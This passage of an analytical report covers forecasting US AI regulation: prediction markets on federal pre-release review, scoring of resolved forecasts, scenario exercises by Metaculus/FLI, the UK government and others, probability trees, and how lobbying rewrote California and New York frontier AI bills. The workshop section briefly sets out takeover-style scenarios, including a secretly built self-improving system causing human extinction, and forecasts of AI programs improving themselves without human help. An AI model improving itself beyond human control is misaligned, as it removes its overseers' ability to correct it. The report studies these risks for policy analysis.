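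Compute reporting has a similar problem. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place* could resolve "yes" only if a rule required every company above 10^26 operations to give the government its training plans, details of who owns and protects the model weights, and its red-teaming results. A rule that required only a notice of compute, like the EU's, would have resolved it "no".

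### A market on government review before release

In May 2026, after press reports that the White House was considering government review of new models before release, several markets opened on whether Trump would order such reviews. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), a machine-written market commentary, records that Kalshi's contract for an order before 2027 rose from 37 to 66 percent on 5 May and fell to 48 percent the next day. It attributes the fall to the voluntary testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI on 5 May, which may have made an order seem less necessary.

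That explanation is plausible but weak, because Octagon AI also attributes the rise to the same agreements. On 6 May, the day the price fell, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett proposed putting models through a safety process "like an FDA drug", which should have raised the price. By 9 May traders had traded only about $2,500 on the contract in total, so a few small orders could have caused either the rise or the fall.

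Polymarket ran its own version, and *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026) reproduces its rules. A "yes" required a law or executive action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal review process for the public release of all or selected new models. Non-binding statements and reviews for the government's own purchases did not count. The rules did not specify whether companies had to take part.

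The contract for an order by 31 May cost 18 cents on 5 May, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* (2026), and 11 cents on 13 May, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. It ended at a tenth of a cent. Trump signed the voluntary order on 2 June, after that contract's deadline but before the 30 June contract's. Struct shows the June contract trading at about 25 cents the next day, and it was at 27 percent on 17 June. Its price would have risen to nearly a dollar if the order had clearly counted.

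This price mixed a forecast of policy with a forecast of how Polymarket's rules would apply. If traders saw a 5 percent chance that Trump would sign a second, mandatory order by the end of June, a price of 25 cents implies a chance of 1 − 0.75/0.95, or about 21 percent, that the voluntary order would count. On that assumption, most of the price reflected how traders thought the rules might apply rather than what they thought the government would do next.

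Kalshi settles disputes over such wording itself, under rules filed with a federal regulator, while holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputes in Polymarket's international market, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. In one dispute, over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May, traders disagreed about whether the sale itself or its later disclosure counted. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that voters upheld "no", and quotes a trader who argued that they had to follow the rules as written, even if they thought the outcome ridiculous. A policy analyst can likewise be right about what a government did and still lose a bet because of how the market's rules are worded.

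Later contracts traded even less. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* was priced at 59 cents on 29 June, up nine cents in a day, after total trading of $524. Another contract, on whether the government would remove a major AI model from public access in the United States by the end of 2026, stood at 44 cents in early July, and Orrery listed no recent trades. That contract counted export controls and any other formal action, so its price is compatible with a 10 percent chance of a standing veto power.

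### What the record shows

Few forecasting questions about AI rules have resolved. One that has is Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), on whether a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's order before November 2028. Its 30 forecasters gave this an 88.5 percent chance, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table scores this forecast and four others. Where no official resolution is available, it uses the outcome implied by events.

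| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: federal AI legislation before 2026 | 1%, at close | No | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus: Biden's order revoked or amended | 88.5% | Yes | 0.0132 |
| Metaculus: compute reporting in place at the end of 2025 | 15%, November 2025 | No | 0.0225 |
| Polymarket: review order by 31 May 2026 | 18%, 5 May 2026 | No | 0.0324 |
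| Manifold: safety law in force before 2026 | 34%, April 2025 | No | 0.1156 |

The average Brier score is 0.037, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent, but that standard is easy to beat when events seldom happen. Someone who had given 5 percent to each of the four events that did not happen would have scored 0.0025 on each, and only the RAND crowd did better. This comparison is a little unfair because the 5 percent rule was chosen after the results were known, and it would have scored badly if Congress had acted.

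Some of the worse scores are due to forecasters not updating their predictions. Trump had revoked the compute-reporting duty ten months before the 15 percent forecast, and a second listing of the same question stood at 5 percent. People who forecast early may never have returned to the question. On Manifold, the 34 percent forecast for a law in force before 2026 was unchanged in December 2025.

Even an unbroken run of correct "no" forecasts would prove little. If ten unrelated events each have a 10 percent chance of happening, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them will. If each has a 1 percent chance, there is a 90 percent chance that none will. Seeing none of the ten happen therefore favours a forecaster who said 1 percent over one who said 10 percent by a ratio of only about 2.6 to 1. The five questions above are also closely related, since they all concern the same federal government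 over a short period.

Defenders of prediction markets can point to elections, where far more money is at stake. On the day of the 2026 midterms, traders gave Democrats a 94 percent chance of winning the House and 75 to 76 percent for the Senate, according to The Block's *Prediction markets bet on Democratic sweep of House, Senate in midterm elections* (2026), and Democrats won both. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists failures from the same year, including a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who lost her primary after markets put her chances at 95 percent, and Flávio Bolsonaro, who lost in Brazil after markets put his at about 80 percent. These misses alone can't show that prices are unreliable, because one in five forecasts at 80 percent should fail. An analyst would also need to count the successes at the same price.

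Accurate prices on elections are weak evidence that prices on AI rules are accurate, because elections are traded far more heavily. Kalshi's midterm trading passed $1.4 billion (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*), more than 200,000 times the amount traded by 9 May on its busiest contract on pre-release review.

Markets on executive orders are also vulnerable to insider trading, because an order depends on one person and a small staff. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had investigated whether a former White House teleprompter operator used advance knowledge of Trump's speeches to trade on Kalshi. Kalshi has since begun to score new markets for risk, and one factor is whether the outcome depends on a single person's decision (The Washington Times, 2026). Insiders can make a price more accurate, but outsiders who expect to lose to them may stay away, leaving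 even fewer traders in the market between leaks.

### Flaws in expert-panel questions

An expert panel avoids some of these problems, since its organisers choose who takes part and can ask everyone to update. But its questions can still be flawed. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict how many of their colleagues would later choose each description as the best match. Critics objected that even the slow version required a lot of progress. In that version, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some modern homes. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no option that fit their view.

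One of the report's authors replied that the "best match" instruction meant the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. He also pointed out that most questions in the survey had objective answers. These replies are reasonable for a question about the middle of the range, but less persuasive for an analyst of strict regulation, who is usually interested in the ends.

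A more technical objection was that the institute had reported the predicted share of votes for a scenario as the probability of that scenario. Suppose a similar question offered "light", "moderate" and "strict" regulation, and a panellist saw a 30 percent chance that Congress would pass a licensing law that everyone would call strict. Nearly all of the panel would choose "strict" if the law passed, and nearly none would otherwise. The panellist could sensibly predict a share of about 30 percent, which is the average expectation, or close to zero, which is the most likely share.

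The author defended the method as a way to reward accuracy where no objective outcome exists. But the institute changed its report in December 2025, and it now describes the result as the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who will choose a scenario.

The format of an answer can matter even more at low probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author considered this a problem specific to very small probabilities and said the panel was testing for such effects. The chance of government licensing by 2028 is probably not that small, but an organiser who asks about it could use both formats and publish the difference.

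Written predictions by experts can be harder to grade than survey forecasts. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews the publication's prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the court has not ruled, so the publication marks the prediction "partially resolved". If the prediction had been split into two questions, the first could have been graded as correct.

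### Recovering a distribution from graded questions

Forecasting how strict a rule will be with yes-or-no questions requires several that share a date and a scope. Existing forecasts allow a rough attempt. In late 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance to mandated safety checks and a 10 percent chance to a formal veto. If a veto would always come with checks, subtraction gives a 15 percent chance of checks without a veto. That is probably too high, because the veto question ends a year earlier and a later deadline could only raise the probability of a veto.

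A better set would have one question for each level of the testing ladder. The first would be "On 31 December 2028, will binding federal law in force require level 1 or higher for large frontier developers?", and the others would ask the same about levels 2 to 5. Binding executive orders could count if every question treats them the same way. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Level | Chance of this level or higher | Chance of exactly this level |
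|---|---|---|
| 0: no duty | 100% | 65% |
| 1: publish a framework | 35% | 5% |
| 2: test and disclose results | 30% | 15% |
| 3: independent audit | 15% | 3% |
| 4: government test | 12% | 4% |
| 5: approval or power to block | 8% | 8% |

Each number in the last column is the chance of reaching that level minus the chance of reaching the next. The median is level 0, and the 80 percent range runs from level 0 to level 4. A forecaster who saw only the 35 percent for "any duty" could not tell how likely the higher levels are.

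Forecasts on related questions must also be consistent. The chance of reaching level 3 can't exceed the chance of reaching level 2, and the chance of a law by one date can't exceed the chance by a later date. Manifold broke the second rule by giving a 69 percent chance that a safety law would be in force before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030. Its probabilities were the same in April and December 2025, so nobody had corrected them. An analyst can replace an inconsistent pair with its average, here 67.5 percent for both dates, but an error that lasts eight months is a reason to distrust the whole set.

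The score for the set is the sum of the five questions' Brier scores, called the ranked probability score. In the example, the total is 0.26 if the outcome is level 0, 0.96 if it is level 2 and 3.26 if it is level 5. On the single question about "any duty", the forecaster would have scored 0.42 whether the outcome was level 2 or level 5, despite having considered a disclosure law about twice as likely as a power to block releases.

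## How are scenarios built, and how are probabilities attached to them?

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, while a scenario is a coherent account of how things could go. A scenario might be that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital network, Congress holds hearings, and a year later a law requires government tests of new models. Because a scenario describes only what could happen, it can't be scored the way a forecast can.

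A company deciding how much to spend on preparing for audits needs a forecast, because the expected benefit depends on how likely audits are. To test whether its release plans could survive a government order to stop, it needs only a scenario, because the test doesn't depend on how likely the order is. Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe strategic foresight, the planning method that uses scenarios, as exploratory rather than predictive. Its users often follow the scenarios with backcasting, in which they pick an outcome they want and work backwards to the policies that would lead to it.

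### The standard method

Most exercises follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to resolve.
2. Give each one two or more possible outcomes, and cross them.
3. Discard combinations that make no sense, and write up the rest as worlds.
4. Name early indicators that would show which world is approaching.
5. Ask which rules would exist in each world.

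The simplest way to build scenarios is to cross two uncertainties, which gives four possible worlds. OECD (2024) crossed how far global AI governance would prioritise "safety and responsibility" with how far it would prioritise "inclusion and access", which gave one ideal world, one bad world and two in between. These scenarios are useful for discussing what governance should achieve, but they can't be used to estimate how strict safety rules will be, because the priority given to safety is an assumption built into each one.

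Adding uncertainties makes scenarios more realistic but increases their number. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512. Analysts then use morphological analysis, which means checking outcomes against each other in small groups and removing combinations that seem incoherent. If they decide that an outcome of one uncertainty can't occur with an outcome of another, they remove 128 of the 512 combinations, so a single mistaken judgement can exclude a quarter of the possible futures.

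Analysts can use indicators to update the probability of each world. Suppose an analyst gives a 30 percent chance to a world in which governments cooperate on AI safety, and thinks a shared testing standard by 2027 is 60 percent likely in that world and 20 percent likely otherwise. If the standard appears by then, the probability of the cooperative world rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 18 percent. An indicator that is equally likely in every world would leave the probabilities unchanged.

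### The 2023 Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, held a two-day workshop that combined scenarios with forecasts. About 20 people took part, including technical experts, policy experts and Metaculus's professional forecasters. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), published that May, reports the results.

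The organisers first described four possible worlds for 2030, based on two uncertainties. One was how fast AI would improve once it became very capable (its "takeoff speed"), and with it whether one developer or several would lead. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

| World | What happens by 2030 | Rules in that world |
|---|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | AI stops at about the level then expected of GPT-5 | Laws, norms and institutions enforce a limit on AI |
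| Gatekeeper | One system, arguably superintelligent, works for the global public good | An international agency prevents rival superintelligences |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | People hand more and more decisions to competing companies' systems, and the human population starts to fall | No effective limit |
| Crash on Takeoff | A company secretly builds a system that improves itself, and humanity dies out | No effective limit |

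The experts then listed developments that could push the world towards each outcome, and the group ranked these as indicators. For the top twenty or so, they identified policies the US government might adopt and steps that leading companies might take together, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Mixed teams, each with at least one professional forecaster, estimated the probabilities. On average only five or six people answered each question, so one person changing their mind can move the median noticeably. Aldred advised readers to treat the numbers as having low to moderate resilience.

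The main policy forecasts were these medians:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Restrictions on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Enforced firmware updates that track how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% |
| Restrictions on programs' access to language models, by 2027 | 7% |
| Those access restrictions and export controls on language models, by 2027 | 5% |
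| A US–China treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs, by 2030 | 16% |
| US limits on the compute used in a training run by 2025, if a moderate AI catastrophe comes first | 30% |
| The same limits by 2025, without such a catastrophe | 10% |

Participants also saw a 50 percent chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027.

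The first forecast in the table soon looked too low. In October 2023, five months after Aldred's report, President Biden's executive order created such a duty. The report doesn't specify whether "by 2026" means that the government would impose the duty at some point before then or that the duty would be in force when 2026 began. On the first reading, the event happened and the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. On the second, the event did not happen, because President Trump had revoked the order by then, and the score is 0.02.

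Participants often reasoned that a catastrophe could win support for policies that would otherwise have little chance. The reporting duty began without a catastrophe and ended because of an election. Neither its start nor its end depended directly on takeoff speed or cooperation between countries. The four worlds also contain either strict limits on AI or no effective ones, so none resembles the disclosure laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed. But the organisers were looking for policies that would reduce the risk of human extinction, and a law requiring summaries of test results may not have met that standard.

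Other assumptions have had mixed success. In a more detailed story for The Pause Perdures, OpenAI developed GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was nearly right, as the company released it that August. The same story had China at least five years behind the leading language models, with no match for GPT-4 when a pause began. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive system in January 2025, trained at a fraction of the cost of Western ones, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the story, only OpenAI with Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the US government could build a model of GPT-5's level. This list omitted xAI, which later completed the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

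The access restrictions were a response to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs from early 2023 that let a language model direct its own work by calling itself repeatedly. Participants worried that such programs could improve themselves without human help. By 2026 the Government Office for Science described leading AI systems in general as increasingly autonomous agents, so a restriction that looked narrow in 2023 could now affect many ordinary products. That probably makes it harder to pass.

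### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has built two sets of scenarios. It wrote the first for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and later published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team consulted more than 70 experts and defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties. They cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13 by removing implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative.

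For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote every world and split job losses and AI adoption into separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. Each world has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Even a capability score of 1 means systems much more capable than today's, because the scale covers plausible outcomes for 2030. The table shows three of the six scores for each world and the government controls in it.

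| World | Capability | Security | Global cooperation | Government controls on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | Trade controls on important AI inputs; legal limits on some uses |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | Western rules have little hold on the leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards for the most capable systems, with only partial compliance internationally |
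| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | The US government steers the leading companies without owning them |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | A US public-private partnership decides who gets access, and when |

The office concluded that policymakers should expect frontier development to remain concentrated in a few companies and testing to become harder as models grow more capable. It expects the effects of AI by 2030 to depend partly on government action, but leaves UK policy out of all five scenarios so that officials can test their own proposals against them. This "policy off" design applies only to the UK. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allies, including the EU, to agree on safety standards, so an official who tests a British proposal in that scenario is assuming that much of the problem of international coordination has already been solved.

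In the Take-Off scenario, the American government can use the best systems first, some allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. This power to delay releases would reach level 5 on the testing ladder if it rested on binding law, yet the government neglects safety because it is racing China. A forecast of "government control over release" would therefore be correct, but a risk analyst would be wrong to treat that control as evidence of careful testing.

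The office gives no probabilities, and they can't be inferred from the number of worlds. Allies share safety standards in one of the five worlds, but this doesn't imply a 20 percent chance, because the share depends on which worlds the office chose to include. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compared its own library of AI crisis scenarios with the five worlds and found, on a first assessment, that every crisis fitted at least two of them. An official who observed one of those crises might therefore learn little about which world is approaching.

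### Exercises that treat regulation as an outcome

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios developed between August 2024 and April 2025 with feedback from about 20 experts. The team listed 25 factors, then kept nine that seemed relevant to decisions and not too dependent on each other. Each could be true or false. One was a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict AI development above some threshold.

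The agreement is central to the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, in which a major AI incident, the Nova Breach, slows the growth of training compute from about 2028. The scenario ends either in Licensed Utopia, with steady progress under controls, or in Unstable Pause, where competition drives developers to start building larger models again. Similar incidents could therefore lead to very different rules a few years later, so an analyst should ask separately whether a law will pass and whether it will last. In Big AI, a scenario without a comparable incident, uncertainty about regulation slows the growth of models around 2027 but does not stop it.

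This design counts regulation as an outcome only when it is very strict. An American law requiring government tests before release would count as "no agreement" if China hadn't joined. The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but chose not to because they wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously rather than ask which was most probable.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked experts to rate policies directly. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey seeks consensus. Of the 203 specialists in European AI policy they invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, or 29 different people in total. In the first round, participants rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability.

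| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Strong global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |

A third statement was that governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models in the next few years because of safety concerns. About 46 percent of the experts considered this unlikely or very unlikely, while 48 percent considered it desirable or very desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this mismatch a desirability–probability gap. It suggests that these experts were not simply predicting what they wanted, as experts who forecast regulation are often suspected of doing.

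The ratings are hard to turn into forecasts. "Likely" might mean 55 percent to one person and 85 percent to another. The group is also small, so each of its 22 members accounts for more than four percentage points of a result, and only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The organisers didn't ask people to revise their first-round answers, so the study shows the range of opinion better than it shows what the group would conclude after discussion. To get usable forecasts, an organiser could keep the desirability question and replace the probability scale with percentages and resolution criteria. Comparing the two sets of answers would also show whether the people who most want a rule give it a higher probability.

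### When authors assume regulation

Some governance scenarios, such as Belfield's proposals, start with the rules already in place. These proposals end with government approval of training runs and releases. Belfield acknowledges that building the institutions needed for this may take decades, but argues that existing institutions will themselves create pressure to close loopholes and bring national rules into line. Belfield attaches no probability to this forecast.

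*Beyond Training* takes four settings as given: domestic regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation, and control through marketplaces and platforms. It rates 20 policy mechanisms in each setting. It rates only three mechanisms as structurally blocked, all under self-regulation. The ratings indicate which mechanisms would suit a treaty, but not how likely a treaty is.

Researchers can reasonably assume that a rule is in force when they estimate how well it would work. Someone else would be wrong to use their result in a risk estimate without accounting for the chance that the rule won't pass. If a testing law would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the law has a 29 percent chance of passing, the overall chance of a dangerous release is 0.29 × 4 + 0.71 × 10, or about 8.3 percent. An analyst who used only the 4 percent figure would report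 less than half of that.

### A two-branch probability tree

A probability tree turns scenarios into a forecast. Each branch is a condition with a conditional forecast, meaning a probability for the law if that condition holds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an analyst is estimating the chance that a federal law at level 2 or higher on the testing ladder will pass by the end of 2028. The analyst sees a 40 percent chance of a serious AI incident before then. If one occurs, a testing law has a 50 percent chance, and if none occurs it has a 15 percent chance. The total is:

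0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, or 29 percent.

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The probability of an incident and the probability of a law if an incident happens each change by 20 percentage points, and the probability of a law without an incident changes by 10.

| Input | Starting value | Total with a lower value | Total with a higher value | Effect of a 10-point change |
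|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident | 40% | 22% (at 20%) | 36% (at 60%) | 3.5 points |
| Chance of a law after an incident | 50% | 21% (at 30%) | 37% (at 70%) | 4 points |
| Chance of a law without an incident | 15% | 23% (at 5%) | 35% (at 25%) | 6 points |

A one-point change in the chance of a law without an incident moves the total probability more than a one-point change in either of the other inputs, because the no-incident branch carries 60 percent of the weight. Scenario writers tend to neglect this branch because it has little drama. The total is 10 percent if all three inputs are at their lower values and 52 percent if all three are at their higher values.

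The same tree can produce a plausible range for how strict the law will be. The analyst gives each branch its own distribution over the testing ladder, then combines the distributions using the 40 and 60 percent weights.

| Level required by federal law | If a serious incident occurs | If none occurs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1: no testing duty | 50% | 85% | 71% |
| 2: test and disclose results | 20% | 10% | 14% |
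| 3: independent audit | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 4: government test | 10% | under 1% | 4% |
| 5: approval or power to block | 10% | under 1% | 4% |

The 90th percentile is level 4 after an incident, level 2 without one and level 3 overall. A company that plans for level 3 would prepare for more than it needs if there is no incident, and might prepare for too little if there is one. It might do better to prepare for level 2 now and write a plan for level 4 that it can start on the day of an incident.

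The chance of a law after an incident, put at 50 percent, depends on when the incident happens, because one in November 2028 would leave Congress almost no time to act by the deadline. The analyst could split the 40 percent chance of an incident into 25 percent for an early one and 15 percent for a late one, then put the chance of a law at 60 percent after an early incident and a third after a late one. The overall forecast would still be 29 percent, but it should now rise to 60 percent after an early incident and only to about 33 percent after a late one.

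"Serious incident" also needs a definition. In the 2023 workshop, a moderate catastrophe was any disaster that led a head of state, minister or similar official from one of five major powers to express public concern. Participants gave such a disaster an 80 percent chance of happening by 2030. A definition this broad makes the condition more likely to be met, but it should lower the conditional forecast, because many qualifying events would be too small to change any votes.

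Trees can also expose inconsistencies between forecasts. If the daily risk behind the workshop's 80 percent forecast had been constant, the chance of a moderate catastrophe before the start of 2025 would have been about one third. The two conditional forecasts would then imply about a 17 percent chance of compute limits by 2025 (1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 10). Yet participants gave only 15 percent to compute restrictions by 2027, two years later. The wording of the two questions may have differed enough to explain this, or different small groups may have answered them.

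A conditional forecast may reflect correlation as well as cause and effect. Workshop participants put the chance that AI programs would recursively improve themselves at 90 percent without restrictions on access to language models and 67 percent with them. Passing the restrictions could cut the risk by less than this 23-point difference, because a country that passes them may also be more cautious in other ways. Similarly, a law that follows an incident may be partly a response to the rapid AI progress that made the incident possible. The distinction doesn't affect the 29 percent total, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign for a policy.

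### Do scenarios mislead?

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture and can make it seem more likely, but it cannot raise the story's probability. The detailed version of The Pause Perdures has at least six steps: OpenAI builds GPT-5, terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians, the discovery leads countries to cooperate, the US proposes a ban on the largest training runs, China agrees, and governments require chips that they can track and shut down. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. A reader who finds every step believable could easily guess something much higher.

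In a small, quick study, members of the public who discussed the first British scenarios with researchers found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, according to the Government Office for Science. The study didn't test whether people overestimated the probability of those risks.

Scenario authors reply that they aren't making predictions. The British office goes further and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. This defence is fair when officials only want to find weaknesses in a plan, but less convincing when they have to divide a budget. Any division implies that some scenarios matter more than others, and readers who aren't given probabilities may weight every scenario equally. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* takes a sensible middle position, that planners should show the whole range of outcomes and not prepare only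 for the most likely one. Planners can do this and still attach probabilities.

Choosing the axes is a harder problem, because the choice determines which causes can appear in the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations left public backlash and the 2024 US election out of its nine main factors because they work through other factors on the list. It said backlash would make a safety agreement more likely. Leaving them out may be sensible for scenarios about AI as a whole, but someone forecasting regulation would want both near the top of the list.

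Using more axes helps only partly, because someone still has to cut hundreds of combinations to a handful. Updating the scenarios also helps, and the British office replaced its set after about three years. To forecast one rule, an analyst can instead work backwards, assuming that the law exists in 2028 and listing the ways it could have come about. In the example, the 15 percent chance of a law without an incident might come from a 30 percent chance that Congress seriously negotiates a national standard. The chance of a testing law would then be 36 percent if it does and 6 percent if it doesn't. The 6 percent covers routes that nobody has thought of. In May 2023, a presidential order on compute reporting might well have been one of those routes.

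## How does lobbying change the rules that are adopted?

An analyst who scores a bill as introduced may correctly predict that it will pass but be wrong about what it will require, because companies, advocacy groups and governors often rewrite bills before they take effect. For example, four frontier AI bills from California, New York and Illinois all included an independent audit requirement at some stage, but only Illinois has enacted one.

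### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and advise the attorney general on possible violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes another version from before the August 2024 amendments. That version included independent audits and required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were and to be able to shut down the resources used for a training run.

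Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener abolished the proposed division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also removed the threat of perjury charges and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. According to Brookings, Anthropic had asked for this last change, which Brookings considered a significant loss of protection.

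Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. Wiener had kept the customer checks and the incident-reporting deadlines, which Anthropic considered too short. Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

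Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports that the earlier version only required them to send to the regulator, and auditors would have to follow binding rules. The earlier version also required developers to specify their tests before training began, which is hard to do when testers design new tests in response to what they find. The amended bill instead required a record of the tests before deployment.

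The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. It passed, but Newsom vetoed it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition by then. Concessions that get a bill through a legislature may therefore do little to persuade a governor to sign it.

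Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was narrower from the start, though legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025. By September they had removed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes this and other cuts to "opposition concerns". The audits would not have begun until 2030. Legislators also:

- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
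- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered with an annual report to the legislature;
- made risk assessments for internally used models confidential.

Incident reporting also became narrower. The July draft would have made a developer report stolen model weights if the theft could lead to safety risks, but an amendment on 5 September limited this to thefts that result in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. The same round of amendments broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had questioned the higher figure at a hearing.

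Nobody has said publicly who asked for each edit. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. A supporter of the bill attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the CCIA opposed the bill unless it was amended, so they are plausible sources of the cuts. But Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, and his office could have insisted on the same changes.

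OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom that a company following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. SB 53 contains a much narrower provision. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that a developer can follow to meet its incident-reporting duty. It is unclear whether the letter influenced that clause.

### New York: the RAISE Act

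The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, required an annual independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It would also have required developers to report the total cost of their training compute to the attorney general. The maximum fine was 5 percent of that cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

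Legislators removed the audit, the cost report and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June. They also replaced maximum fines based on a percentage of training compute spending with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This lowered the maximum first fine from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute, but raised the maximums for developers that had spent less than $200 million.

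New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the legislature passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the audit in the introduced bill, and the text that both chambers passed, as published by the New York State Senate, contains no audit. Published accounts often get this sequence wrong. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit among the duties that the governor's later amendment removed, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also says that New York had first passed an audit requirement. An analyst who attributed the loss to the governor would overestimate how much she changed and underestimate how much the legislature had already given up.

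The bill as passed still prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the prohibition. MultiState predicted in June 2025 that companies would lobby heavily and that Governor Kathy Hochul might demand changes in exchange for her signature. Such demands are easy to make in New York because a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the following year.

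AI companies and start-ups urged New York to follow California's SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and Hochul opened the talks by proposing California's wording almost unchanged. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and the reasonable-belief test, and secured the new oversight office. The clause on safety plans would require developers to explain how they "handle" risks, whereas California's law requires them to explain how they "approach" them.

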